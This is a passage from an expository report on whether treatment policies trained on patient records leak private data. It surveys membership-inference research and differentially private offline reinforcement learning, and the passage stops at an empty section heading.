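Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TRAJDELETER*, found the same pattern in a different measurement. While developing a way to make policies forget trajectories, they needed to check whether a policy had learned from a given one. The obvious check is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, which in Q-learning is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. This error should be smaller on a trajectory the policy has memorised.

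Gong and colleagues trained six algorithms on three simulated robots, leaving out 10%, 15% or 20% of the trajectories. When one collector had produced all the data, the error was nearly the same on trajectories that the policy had and hadn't seen. For the hopper with 10% left out, it averaged 6.5 on both. When the omitted trajectories came from an expert collector and the rest from a mediocre one, the average gap rose to 37.9. They conclude that the collector may explain the difference and that the error is a poor test of whether a trajectory was in the training data. A policy could still have memorised a few trajectories without much effect on these averages.

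The best evidence that reinforcement learning leaves traces of individual training items comes from language models. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that practise mathematics problems and receive a reward when a program confirms the answer. They compared each model with its version from before this training, looking at how often it solved a problem and how much its responses had changed. Their test would rank a problem from the training set above one from outside it about 80% of the time. The signal was weaker for problems that the model could already solve.

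This result applies only loosely to treatment policies. The language models learned from their own attempts, while an offline policy learns from what doctors did. Liu and colleagues also needed the model's weights and an earlier version of it, but a policy trained from scratch on patient records has no useful earlier version.

### Could an attacker do this in a hospital?

Even if the robot attack detects single trajectories, it would be hard to run against a patient. The attacker needs the patient's full sequence of doses, and the few people who have that would learn little from finding out that the patient was in the training data, unless the patients in that data shared something that the rest of the record doesn't show. For example, if a hospital had trained a sepsis policy only on patients who later developed dementia, knowing that a patient was in the training data would reveal the dementia.

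The attacker also needs similar trajectories to train shadow policies. A researcher with access to MIMIC has them but can already read the MIMIC records. An outsider attacking a policy from a hospital that never shared its records would need MIMIC patients to resemble that hospital's patients.

Then the attacker must run the policy from the patient's starting condition. This is quick in a robot simulator, but with patients it requires a simulator such as the AI Clinician's transition table. The simulated patient may respond differently each time, so two runs from the same starting condition could lead to different treatments. This would make the comparison with the real patient's doses much noisier.

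The figures for groups of 50 mostly don't apply to individual patients. Gomrokchi and colleagues suggest that this type of attack suits chatbots, where one person supplies many conversations. People in the AI Clinician's sepsis data averaged 1.2 admissions each. Fifty admissions would usually come from fifty people, so the attack would show that somebody had used that hospital's data.

False alarms also limit the attack. In the best single-trajectory result, for the hopper at 500 steps, the attack caught 75% of members and had an overall accuracy of 84%. If the test had equal numbers of members and non-members, it must also have flagged about 7% of non-members. At those rates, an attacker who tested 1,000 patients, 10 of whom were in the training data, would flag 7 or 8 of the 10 and about 69 of the other 990, so only about one flagged patient in ten would be a member.

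### Recovering the setting or the dataset

A policy can also reveal facts about the environment it was trained in. Pan and colleagues attacked policies that steer a robot through a building, represented as a grid of 49 squares. Each policy received only the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attacker knew where the goal was, the rewards and some architectural rules, such as that walls are one square thick, but not where the walls were.

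The attacker began with random floor plans, trained a policy on each, and compared its choices with those of the real policy. The attacker then combined and altered the plans whose policies matched best to make the next generation. Across 20 floor plans, the attack got 95.83% of the squares right when the policy gave a probability for every possible move, and 89.55% when it gave only its chosen move, compared with 69% and 61% for random search.

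In a second experiment, the attacker had a short list of possible settings, such as five road surfaces for a simulated racing car or six versions of a robot with different joints and weights. The attacker trained shadow policies in each setting, measured how well each policy performed in every setting, and trained a classifier on the scores. The classifier picked the right setting 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the task.

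For a treatment policy, the setting is how a group of patients responds to treatment. The AI Clinician's 750 recommendations are far from enough to determine its table of transition probabilities. The second experiment is easier to imagine in medicine, where someone with simulators built from several hospitals' data might work out which hospital a policy came from.

Du and colleagues show that a policy's behaviour can identify the dataset it was trained on. Their method, ORL-Auditor, is meant for a data owner who suspects that somebody has trained a policy on a stolen copy. The owner trains 15 shadow policies on the dataset, each from a different random start, and a critic network that estimates the total future reward of any action in the data. For each trajectory, the owner records the action the suspect policy would take at every step, and the critic scores these actions. A statistical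 test then compares how far these scores are from the shadow policies' average with how far the shadow policies' own scores are. The owner concludes that the suspect policy was trained on the data unless the test finds that its scores are an outlier.

The method was right more than 95% of the time in most tests, including those on robot datasets published by Google and DeepMind. Adding heavy random noise to the policy's actions made detection harder, but it also cut the performance of one algorithm's policies by up to 25%. A company that hid the source of a treatment policy this way would give patients less accurate doses.

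ORL-Auditor gives a verdict on each trajectory, but every suspect policy in the main experiments had learned from either the whole dataset or one gathered by a different collector. The tests therefore show that a hospital might catch someone who misused its records, but not whether the method could detect that a single trajectory was missing from the training data. Catching misuse protects patients more than it exposes them, because the hospital already has all the data.

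The third thing a policy might leak is its reward. Prakash, Husain and colleagues try to reconstruct a private reward from a policy's behaviour, even when the policy was trained with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any one piece of data. The AI Clinician's reward is already public, so reconstructing it would reveal nothing new. A reward derived from clinicians' notes, like that of Tan and colleagues, might be more sensitive.

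### Would a clinical policy leak more or less?

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no attack on a policy trained on patient records. The search didn't cover medical databases or news reports, so one may exist. The closest result is in *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis* (2022), where a membership attack on a diagnostic model for sepsis worked only when the privacy protection in training was weak.

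Nobody has measured this leakage in clinical policies, so the following is inferred from how they work. Several features should reduce leakage. The AI Clinician chooses from 25 treatments, whereas the robots' actions combine three to eight continuous forces. A choice from 25 carries at most 4.6 bits of information, so all 750 recommendations together carry about 3,500 bits, or 435 bytes. That is about a quarter of a bit for each of the 13,666 admissions in the training set, and determining whether one person is in the data can take a full bit. The list of recommendations therefore can't expose everyone, but it could expose a few people if their care determined the recommendation in a rare state.

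Grouping patients into 750 states helps for a similar reason. In a common state, hundreds of patients share the policy's entry, so one person hardly affects it. Sepsis trajectories are also short, with at most 18 steps. In the robot experiments, attacks on single half-cheetah trajectories were 55% accurate at 10 steps and 68% at 30, and even those figures may reflect the data collector.

Other features should increase leakage. Patient datasets are small, so one patient has more influence than one robot trajectory. The AI Clinician's training set holds at most 246,000 steps, while Du and colleagues used between 500,000 and 2 million for each robot. Neural-network policies that take dozens of measurements directly have no 435-byte limit, and an attacker can enter a known patient's exact values. The MIMIC Sepsis IQL policy on Hugging Face also returns a score for every treatment. In Pan and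 colleagues' floor-plan experiment, the policy that gave this kind of detail leaked more than the one that gave only its choice.

The randomness of medical care could make an attack harder, because two similar patients may get different doses and have different outcomes, so a recorded trajectory should match the policy's output less closely than a robot's would. It could also make an attack easier, because a learning algorithm can fit a chance outcome as if it were a pattern. If a patient recovered after an unusual dose, a flexible network might learn to recommend that dose to anyone with nearly the same measurements, and an attacker who knew the patient's history could check for that recommendation.

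Researchers with access to MIMIC could test most of this. They would split the sepsis admissions at random by patient, train a policy on one half, and see whether any attack can distinguish patients in that half from the rest. Splitting by patient prevents the same person from having admissions in both halves, which would make the comparison less clear.

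## Which patients are most exposed?

Researchers usually report a privacy attack's average success across all the records they test. An attack that looks no better than guessing on average can still succeed almost every time against a few patients. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured the risk to each patient and found this pattern in seven clinical datasets. Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning". The study tested models that make diagnoses and predictions, not models that recommend treatments.

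### The likelihood-ratio attack

The shadow-model attack on robot policies used one classifier for every trajectory. If applied to patients, it would treat 90% confidence the same way for everyone, whereas the likelihood-ratio attack estimates what confidence would be normal for each patient.

Suppose a model predicts whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed. Almost any model will be confident about a man having a heart attack, so high confidence reveals nothing about him. High confidence that a healthy-looking young woman with a headache needed a bed is more suspicious, because a model has little reason to expect it unless it trained on her record. The attack has four steps:

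1. The attacker enters the patient's record into the model and notes its confidence in the outcome that actually occurred.
2. The attacker trains shadow models on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and enters the record into each.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the confidence of the models that had the record and another to the rest. Each confidence *p* first becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), because the raw percentages don't follow a bell curve.
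4. The attacker calculates how likely the real model's confidence is under each curve. If it is much likelier under the curve for models that had the record, the patient was probably in the training data.

Someone who holds the whole dataset can use the same idea to measure how exposed each record is. For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given record and 100 had not. They then calculated:

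AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the transformed confidence among models trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for the other models. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUC is the chance that a model trained on the record has higher confidence on it than a model that wasn't. At 0.5 the attacker learns nothing, and at 1 the attacker is always right.

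For example, if training on a record raises the typical confidence from 75% to 90%, the log-odds rise from 1.1 to 2.2. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, the AUC is 0.94. If training raises confidence only from 89.5% to 90%, the AUC is 0.53.

Recognising one record is enough to reveal a patient, so each patient's score is the highest among their records. Picking the highest inflates the scores a little, but with 100 models on each side, chance moves an unexposed record's score by only about 0.04, which is too little to raise it from 0.5 to 0.95.

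### Near-perfect success against a few

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | Eye disease |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Type of skin condition |
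| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

In every dataset, average success was close to guessing, but a small group of patients had scores near 1. Such a small group can have little effect on the average. If one patient in 1,000 scored 0.99 and everyone else 0.50, the average would be 0.5005.

Of the seven datasets, MIMIC-IV-ED is the most similar to the data used to train treatment policies. It comes from the emergency department of the same Boston hospital as the AI Clinician's training data, and each visit is a row of 64 facts, such as age, blood pressure and main complaint. The team used a neural network with only about 1.5 million parameters and took steps to prevent overfitting, so careless training doesn't explain the result.

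More powerful models exposed more people. On the skin images, the share of people for whom attacks reached an AUC of 0.95 or more was zero for the smallest model, then 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for the next three. The last increase came from doubling the width and height of the images given to the same type of network, so image detail seems to matter as well as model size. The trend was similar on the much larger CheXpert dataset, but attacks succeeded less often. Knolle and colleagues cite a theory that accuracy and exposure rise together because a model has to fit unusual cases closely to do well on other unusual cases.

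According to the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the patient's data, perhaps from a cyberattack, and models trained on similar data. The copy doesn't have to be complete. When Knolle and colleagues kept only 20 of the 64 facts in MIMIC-IV-ED, covering age, sex, main complaints and the measurements taken on arrival, the attack generally became less effective, but some patients still had high scores.

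The team also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download, using a newer version of the method and a single ready-made shadow model. The average AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. These results suggest that an attacker with few resources can succeed, although the attack may partly have told hospitals apart, since the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another. The robot experiments have the same weakness. Knolle and colleagues reply that a real attacker would face such differences too. The near-perfect scores are therefore best read as the risk from a well-prepared attacker with data much like the hospital's own.

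### Why minority patients are at higher risk

Knolle and colleagues then looked at the most exposed 1% of records in each dataset. In MIMIC-IV-ED, patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared in this group 126% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. Black patients appeared 31% more often, and patients with cancer 18% more often. A record's chance of being in the group was about 2.3% for Medicaid patients, 1.3% for Black patients and 1.2% for cancer patients, compared with 1% if the risk were equal.

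The mammogram results were more extreme. Findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed images as in the whole dataset. The models had been trained only to estimate breast density, so a patient can stand out because of something a model wasn't trained to predict.

Small groups tended to be over-represented among the most exposed patients, probably because a model has few similar patients to learn from and so relies more on each one. The link with group size was only weak to moderate, so group size explains at most part of the difference. Adding noise during training can protect these patients, though it may reduce accuracy more for them than for others.

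### What does a positive result tell an attacker?

The false alarms that limited the robot attack matter here too. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the data, and the attack catches 60 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 9,900, that adds 99 false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged person really is a member:

P(member | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 38%

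If the attack flags only 0.1% of non-members, there are about 10 false alarms, and the chance that a flagged patient is a member rises to 86%. For this reason, researchers now judge attacks by how many members they catch at a very low false-positive rate, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains.

By the same arithmetic, even near-perfect scores can leave an attacker unsure. If the two bell curves are equally wide, an attack with an AUC of 0.95 catches such a patient about half the time at a 1% false-positive rate. An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion about the patient and gets a positive result would be right only about a third of the time. Catching 60% at a 0.1% false-positive rate takes an AUC of about 0.99.

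A stronger initial suspicion helps an attacker more than a better attack does. For example, an employer might know that a worker was in intensive care at the Boston hospital during the years MIMIC-III covers. About 28% of the admissions in that database belong to the AI Clinician's sepsis group, and 22% were in its training set. If an attack detects 60% of training-set members with a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result would raise the chance that the worker had sepsis from 28% to about 95%.

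An attacker who had only the worker's temperature, pulse and blood pressure would learn the diagnosis this way, but one who had the full chart would already know it. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A blood test may look unremarkable, but everyone in that model's training data had cancer, so learning that a patient's test was in the data reveals the diagnosis. In the university's announcement, Knolle imagines a patient who recovered from cancer years ago and whose insurer learns through a data company that a tumour model was trained on their records. The insurer raises the premium, and the patient may never find out why.

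### Remembering a patient or making a good guess?

Attackers might also ask a model directly for a diagnosis. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied EHRMamba2, a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. They trained it on MIMIC-IV to continue a patient's record, which it treats as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. They proposed six tests:

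| Test | What it checks | Result for EHRMamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Can the model reproduce a patient's next 100 codes? | Better with more known codes, but the closest matches were mostly routine lab tests |
| Sensitivity | Does it predict a stigmatised condition after the team removes related codes? | More often with more known codes |
| Probing | Can a classifier find such a condition in the model's internal summary of the patient? | About as well as guessing |
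| Membership | Is the model more confident about training patients? | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Does the prediction depend on the patient's exact age? | Similar predictions at similar ages in the examples shown |
| Subgroup | Are patients with very rare codes, or aged 85 and over, more exposed? | Two rare codes raised concern; no leaks found among older patients |

The attacker's prior knowledge made a large difference in the sensitivity test. The team counted a prediction as positive if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the model's continuations. The model made no positive predictions when given only demographic information, but it made 387 across infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness when given the first 50 codes of a record. Between 41% and 72% of these were correct, depending on the category. The model still missed most patients with these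 conditions, finding 2% of those with an infectious disease and 11% of those with a mental illness.

More correct predictions don't prove that the model remembered anyone, since a good doctor who reads 50 entries in a chart will also guess better than one who reads none. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and Tonekaboni and colleagues accept this as a sound inference. They were more worried by the case of a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations with no obvious clue. That prediction may not show memorization either, since drinking is a common cause of falls.

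The perturbation test is meant to settle such cases. If the prediction disappears when the team changes a detail specific to the patient, the model has probably memorised that patient. The test worked on a toy model the team had built to memorise one pattern. But the only personal detail EHRMamba2 takes is age, so the test would miss memorisation that depended on an unusual series of drugs and not on age.

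Comparing patients in the training data with similar patients outside it gives more convincing evidence. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, using a language model trained on 378,035 notes from American family doctors. They gave the model facts about a patient, had it write a note, and checked whether the note disclosed a sensitive diagnosis. When they gave it age, sex, job and family details, the results were close to chance. They also gave it the patient's name and date of birth, plus the date, doctor and place of their last appointment, most of which an appointment reminder contains. With these details, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV among notes that mentioned the condition. These scores were 0.29 and 0.32 higher than for matched patients outside the training data, so the model was disclosing what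 it had learned about these individuals.

The experiment is close to a worst case, because the notes still contained names and every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis. Even so, it is a reason for concern about treatment policies that learn from clinicians' notes.

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, found much less leakage from Llemr, a language model tuned to answer questions about de-identified MIMIC-IV records. They compared its confidence on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with its confidence on 10,000 others. The AUC was 0.54, and at a 1% false-positive rate the attack identified 1.46% of the training pairs. Rewording the questions and answers, as an attacker without the exact text would have to, made almost no difference. If an attacker thought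 there was a 1% chance that a pair was in the training data, a positive result would raise that to about 1.5%. However, these are average results from a simple attack on one model, without shadow models, so a few patients could easily be more exposed.

### Do these results apply to treatment policies?

Treatment policies may memorise patient records. They often learn from the same hospital's records as Knolle and colleagues' emergency models, but from far fewer of them. The AI Clinician trained on 13,666 admissions, while each emergency model trained on about 100,000 patients. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* notes that small hospital cohorts often produce models that memorise heavily.

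Some policies also contain a component much like a diagnostic model. The robot policies were trained with batch-constrained Q-learning, which includes an imitation network. In a hospital, this network would predict the doctor's dose, and the recorded dose would be the correct answer. An attacker who could see the network's probabilities could use the likelihood-ratio attack almost unchanged.

Each patient also contributes many steps. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, found that attacks on language models revealed more when they pooled all of a patient's records. By a rough calculation, an attack with an AUC of 0.55 on a single four-hour step would reach about 0.70 by combining 18 independent steps. The real gain would be smaller because steps from the same stay resemble each other.

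The closest evidence on intensive-care time series comes from *Embedding-Space Data Augmentation to Prevent Membership Inference Attacks* (Fracarolli, Staniek and Riezler, 2025). The paper's model uses 24 hours of a patient's measurements to forecast what comes next. The attack flags a stretch of data as part of the training set if the forecast error is below the average error in training. On MIMIC-III it flagged about 66% of members and 19% of non-members, a ratio of 3.55. On eICU, a larger database from more than 200 American hospitals, the ratio was 1.32. A ratio of 3.55 raises a 1% suspicion that a patient's data was used in training to only about 3.5%, but this was a weak attack, and again the figures are averages.

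One reason to expect less leakage is that a recommended dose contains limited detail. Another is that Q-learning has no fixed correct answer to memorise, because it updates each value towards its own estimate of the next one. This may be why Gong and colleagues found nearly the same average error on trajectories a policy had trained on and those it hadn't.

The type of model probably matters most. In a follow-up study, *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on random halves of the patients in MIMIC-IV-ED and checked how many training records changed the model's predictions for those same records. The share was 0.77% for logistic regression (a simple weighted sum), 3.61% for a neural network and 93.53% for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A detectable change doesn't mean an attack would succeed, because comparing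 100 models with 100 others can reveal very small shifts. But the differences are large enough to suggest that a developer's choice of model could affect far more patients than any other decision about the policy.

The same study found a risk that doesn't require an attacker, which is that including a patient's earlier visits in the training data also changed the models' predictions for some of that patient's later visits. This happened in 0.12% of cases for the neural network and 2.25% for the random forest. In tests that included heart tracings and X-rays, models were more likely to miss a patient's new condition if they had trained on data from when that patient was healthier. Similarly, a returning patient's past response to treatment might influence a treatment policy's recommendations, even if the patient now has a different illness.

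Patients with unusual combinations of illness and treatment, and patients from groups with few members in the data, would be most at risk from a treatment policy. Nobody has counted them, but it could be done by training 200 policies on random halves of the patients, then comparing the scores each patient gets from policies trained with and without their data. Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating their audit of seven datasets would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so computing time shouldn't stop a hospital from checking a policy before releasing it.

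## How can a policy be trained so that no single patient shapes it?

Komorowski's rule of discarding any treatment with five or fewer occurrences in a state doesn't reliably protect privacy, because an attacker could exploit the cutoff. If the attacker knows of five occurrences and the policy still includes the treatment, there must have been a sixth, perhaps in the care of the patient the attacker is investigating. Any fixed cutoff has this weakness, because one patient can push a count past it. Differential privacy avoids it by adding enough random noise to hide the largest change that any one patient could cause.

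### What does the guarantee cover?

Suppose a hospital trains a policy on its records, then swaps one patient's record for someone else's and trains again. Because training includes random noise, either run could produce any of a huge number of policies. The method is differentially private if each possible policy is almost equally likely in both runs. Someone who sees the policy can then hardly tell which set of records produced it.

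Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets U and U′ that differ in one unit of data, and for any set E of possible outputs:

P[M(U) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(U′) ∈ E] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much one unit of data can raise the probability of an output. The limit is a factor of about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour is in the data. Leaving δ aside, seeing a policy trained with an ε of 1 can raise that to at most 2.7%. With an ε of 10, it could in principle rise to 99.6%.

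The other number, δ, allows a small probability that the limit fails. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of patients. A hospital that published each patient's full record with a 10% probability would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, but with 1,000 patients it would expose about 100 of them.

The guarantee applies to each patient separately, whatever else the attacker knows. This is its main advantage over testing a policy with attacks, since Knolle and colleagues found models that looked safe on average but exposed a few patients almost completely. An attack that flags 60% of patients in the training data and 0.1% of other patients is 600 times as likely to flag someone in the data. No attack can do this if ε is below 6.4, the natural logarithm of 600, and δ is tiny.

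Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. If a policy shows that patients with failing kidneys do badly on large amounts of fluid, an attacker can apply that to a neighbour whether or not the neighbour's record was in the data. Differential privacy also doesn't protect the original records, which the hospital still holds.

### Adding noise to a count

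Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many patients received no drugs in a particular state. The *sensitivity* of this number, written Δ, is the most it can change when one unit of data changes. If each patient counts once, Δ is 1. The Gaussian mechanism adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation:

σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

With an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise, σ, is about 9.7. If the true count is 6, the published number will usually fall between −13 and 25, which is too wide a range to tell 6 from 5. If the true count is 600, it will usually fall between 581 and 619, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The noise stays the same size as the count grows, so counts of common treatments lose little accuracy, while counts of rare ones lose nearly all of it.

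If the hospital counts four-hour blocks instead of patients, one person could add 18 to the count by staying in the same state for three days. The sensitivity is then 18, so the noise must be 18 times larger.

Two rules let researchers build learning methods out of steps like this. Under *composition*, budgets add up. If a hospital publishes two counts with an ε of 0.5 each, the total is at most 1. Budgets also add up across separate studies, so if one team trains a policy on MIMIC-III and another on MIMIC-IV, each with an ε of 1, the total for a patient in both databases is at most 2.

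Under *post-processing*, any further calculation preserves the privacy guarantee as long as it doesn't use the patient records again. For example, the hospital can round a published count of −3 up to zero.

Learning a policy takes many steps, and adding up the ε of each step overstates the total privacy loss. Researchers therefore often measure the loss with ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. A step whose result is released with Gaussian noise of variance Δ²/(2ρ) has a loss of ρ. These losses add up across steps, and the total ρ converts back to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). At a δ of 0.00001, a ρ of 0.02 corresponds to an ε of about 1, and a ρ of 1 to an ε of about 7.8.

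### One step, one stay or one patient?

The definition refers to "one unit of data" and leaves researchers to choose the unit, so two policies with the same ε can protect patients to very different degrees.

| Unit of protection | What the noise hides | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | One four-hour step | The pattern of a whole stay |
| Trajectory | One hospital stay | The combined effect of several stays |
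| Patient | Every stay by one person | General patterns only |
| Clinician | Every case that one doctor or clinic handled | Possibly the patients' conditions |

The group-privacy rule converts a guarantee for one unit of data into a weaker one for a person who contributes several. If a method is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one unit, it is (kε, k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ)-differentially private for a person with *k* units.

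For example, *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a sepsis dataset of 5,000 MIMIC-III patients with about 85,000 transitions, or about 17 per patient. Suppose someone trained a policy on it with an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 0.00001 for each transition. For a patient with 17 transitions, ε would be 8.5 and δ would be about 0.5, which is practically no guarantee. This general rule is pessimistic, and for Gaussian noise researchers can instead multiply the privacy parameter ρ by the square of the number of transitions, which gives an ε of about 10 at the original δ. That guarantee is still very weak, and it would be weaker for patients with longer stays.

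It helps to check which unit each privacy budget applies to before comparing budgets. *PrivORL* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, generates artificial datasets in two versions, one that protects transitions and one that protects trajectories.

Most private methods for training treatment policies protect one trajectory, assuming each person contributes only one. Some patients in the AI Clinician's data have several admissions, and the bound on privacy loss for someone with three would be three times the stated ε. The simplest solution is to keep one stay per person, as *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* does. For the AI Clinician, this would discard 2,590 admissions, about 15% of the data.

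### Scoring a policy privately

The first private methods in this field only estimated how good a policy was. Those estimates are worth protecting too, because off-policy evaluation can depend on a few dozen patients.

Balle, Gomrokchi and Precup (2016), in *Differentially Private Policy Evaluation*, estimated the value of each state under the policy that produced the data. For each state, they averaged the rewards that followed each trajectory's first visit. They then fitted a simple weighted formula to these averages and added Gaussian noise to the weights.

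Deciding how much noise to add was hard. If only one patient ever reached a state, that patient alone would determine its value. Noise large enough for this worst case would never shrink, however many patients the hospital added. Balle and colleagues therefore based the amount of noise on how many trajectories visited each state. But that amount could then reveal information about a patient, for instance if it jumped when the patient left the dataset. They solved this with smooth sensitivity, a technique that lets the amount change only slightly when one trajectory changes.

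They tested the method on an artificial chain of 40 states representing stages of recovery. At each step, the simulated patient had an even chance of staying put or moving on, and earned a reward of 1 at the end. With enough trajectories, the private estimates came close to the ordinary ones. However, although the ε of 0.1 was strict, δ was also 0.1, as in the example of the hospital that publishes one record in ten, so the experiment shows little about how much accuracy is lost under strong privacy. Merging neighbouring states in pairs helped the private methods reach good accuracy with less data, because each trajectory then had less influence on any one value.

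*Privacy Preserving Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, Thomas and Miklau, 2019) extended private scoring to policies other than the one that produced the data, which is what a hospital needs before it adopts a learned policy. The method adds noise during learning instead of at the end. At each update, it picks one trajectory at random and calculates how the estimate should change to fit that trajectory. If the change is larger than a set limit, the method shrinks it to the limit, then adds noise and applies it.

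On the 40-state chain, with an ε of 0.1 and a much safer δ of 0.00001, the method was about ten times as accurate as the earlier methods. Xie and colleagues also tested it on a toy problem with a car in a valley and on a simulator of HIV treatment with six measurements and four possible treatments. None of the tests used real patients' records.

Their analysis also shows that, with updates of a constant size, running private learning for too long makes the estimate worse. Each update uses part of the privacy budget, so more updates mean more noise in each one. Xie and colleagues also assumed that developers could choose the update size using similar public data, because tuning it on the private records would leak information that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover.

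### Learning from noisy counts

Qiao and Wang were the first to learn a policy offline with differential privacy. Their basic method suits a table like the AI Clinician's, with a limited number of states and treatments, and its unit of protection is one trajectory. It works like this:

1. For each time step, count how often patients in each state received each treatment, and how often each next state followed.
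2. Add Gaussian noise with variance 2H/ρ to every count, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. Set negative results to zero.
3. Adjust the noisy counts so that the next states add up to the total for each treatment.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities from these counts. If a treatment's count is no higher than a threshold E, ignore it and treat every next state as equally likely.
5. Work backwards from the last step, calculating Q-values with the Bellman equation and subtracting a penalty that is larger where the counts are smaller.
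6. Recommend the treatment with the highest remaining value in each state.

The variance in the second step is Δ²/(2ρ), where Δ is the sensitivity of the counts. At each of the H steps, replacing one patient's trajectory lowers one treatment count and raises another, and does the same to the next-state counts. That makes 4H changes of 1 each, so Δ² is 4H and the variance is 2H/ρ. The program doesn't use the records after this step, so the rest is post-processing and doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

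The threshold is:

E = 4 × √(H × ln(4HS²A / β) / ρ)

S is the number of states, A is the number of treatments, and β is the accepted chance that some of the noise exceeds its expected range. With 20 steps, 2 states, 100 treatments, a ρ of 1 and a β of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 6.3, and E is about 64. When a noisy count is below E, real visits can't be distinguished from noise. The threshold serves the same purpose as Komorowski's cutoff of five, but it applies to noisy counts, so an attacker can't use it to deduce that a particular patient was in the data.

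The penalty makes the policy cautious about treatments with little evidence. For a noisy count ñ above E, it is:

√2 × √(V × L / (ñ − E)) + 16 × S × H × E × L / ñ

V measures how much the value of the next state varies, and L is a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem. The first part of the penalty covers ordinary uncertainty, and the second covers the added noise. When ñ is no higher than E, the penalty is large enough to cancel any value the treatment might have.

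Qiao and Wang prove that the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most two amounts. One is nearly the same as without privacy and shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. The privacy cost shrinks much faster. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is:

S × H^2.5 / (n × d × ε)

With 100 times as many patients, the ordinary error is 10 times smaller and the error added by privacy protection is 100 times smaller. This is the basis for the claim that privacy protection adds almost no error when the dataset is large enough.

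The loss in policy quality depends heavily on *d*, the probability of the rarest combination of state and treatment that the doctors' policy produces at any step. If *d* is 1 in 1,000, then 20,000 patients supply only about 20 examples of that combination, and the loss depends more on those 20 than on the total. The proof also assumes that the records cover at least one best policy. If they don't, the policy may be poor, but the privacy guarantee still holds because it depends only on the noise.

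The constants in the penalty also matter. With the numbers from the example above, the second part of the penalty would stay above 20, the highest possible total reward, until more than 20,000 patients had received the same treatment in the same state at the same step. Constants in proofs like this are usually much larger than necessary, and a developer could use smaller ones without weakening privacy. But choosing them by trial and error on the patients' records would use up more of the privacy budget.

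Qiao and Wang ran their experiment on a second version of the method, which describes each state and treatment with a set of features and assumes that values are a weighted sum of them. They used a synthetic problem with 2 states, 100 actions and 20 steps, and varied the number of trajectories from 5 to 1,000. Even with 1,000 trajectories, each of the 200 state-action combinations would get an average of five visits per step, and the basic method would have discarded data that sparse. Features make such small datasets usable because every trajectory helps to estimate the same few weights.

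The private version did slightly worse than the same algorithm without noise, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. It usually beat an older algorithm that had no privacy protection. These results support the theory, but they come from a problem with only two states, so they are weak evidence of how well the algorithm would work for patients with 48 measurements.

### Training a neural network with noise

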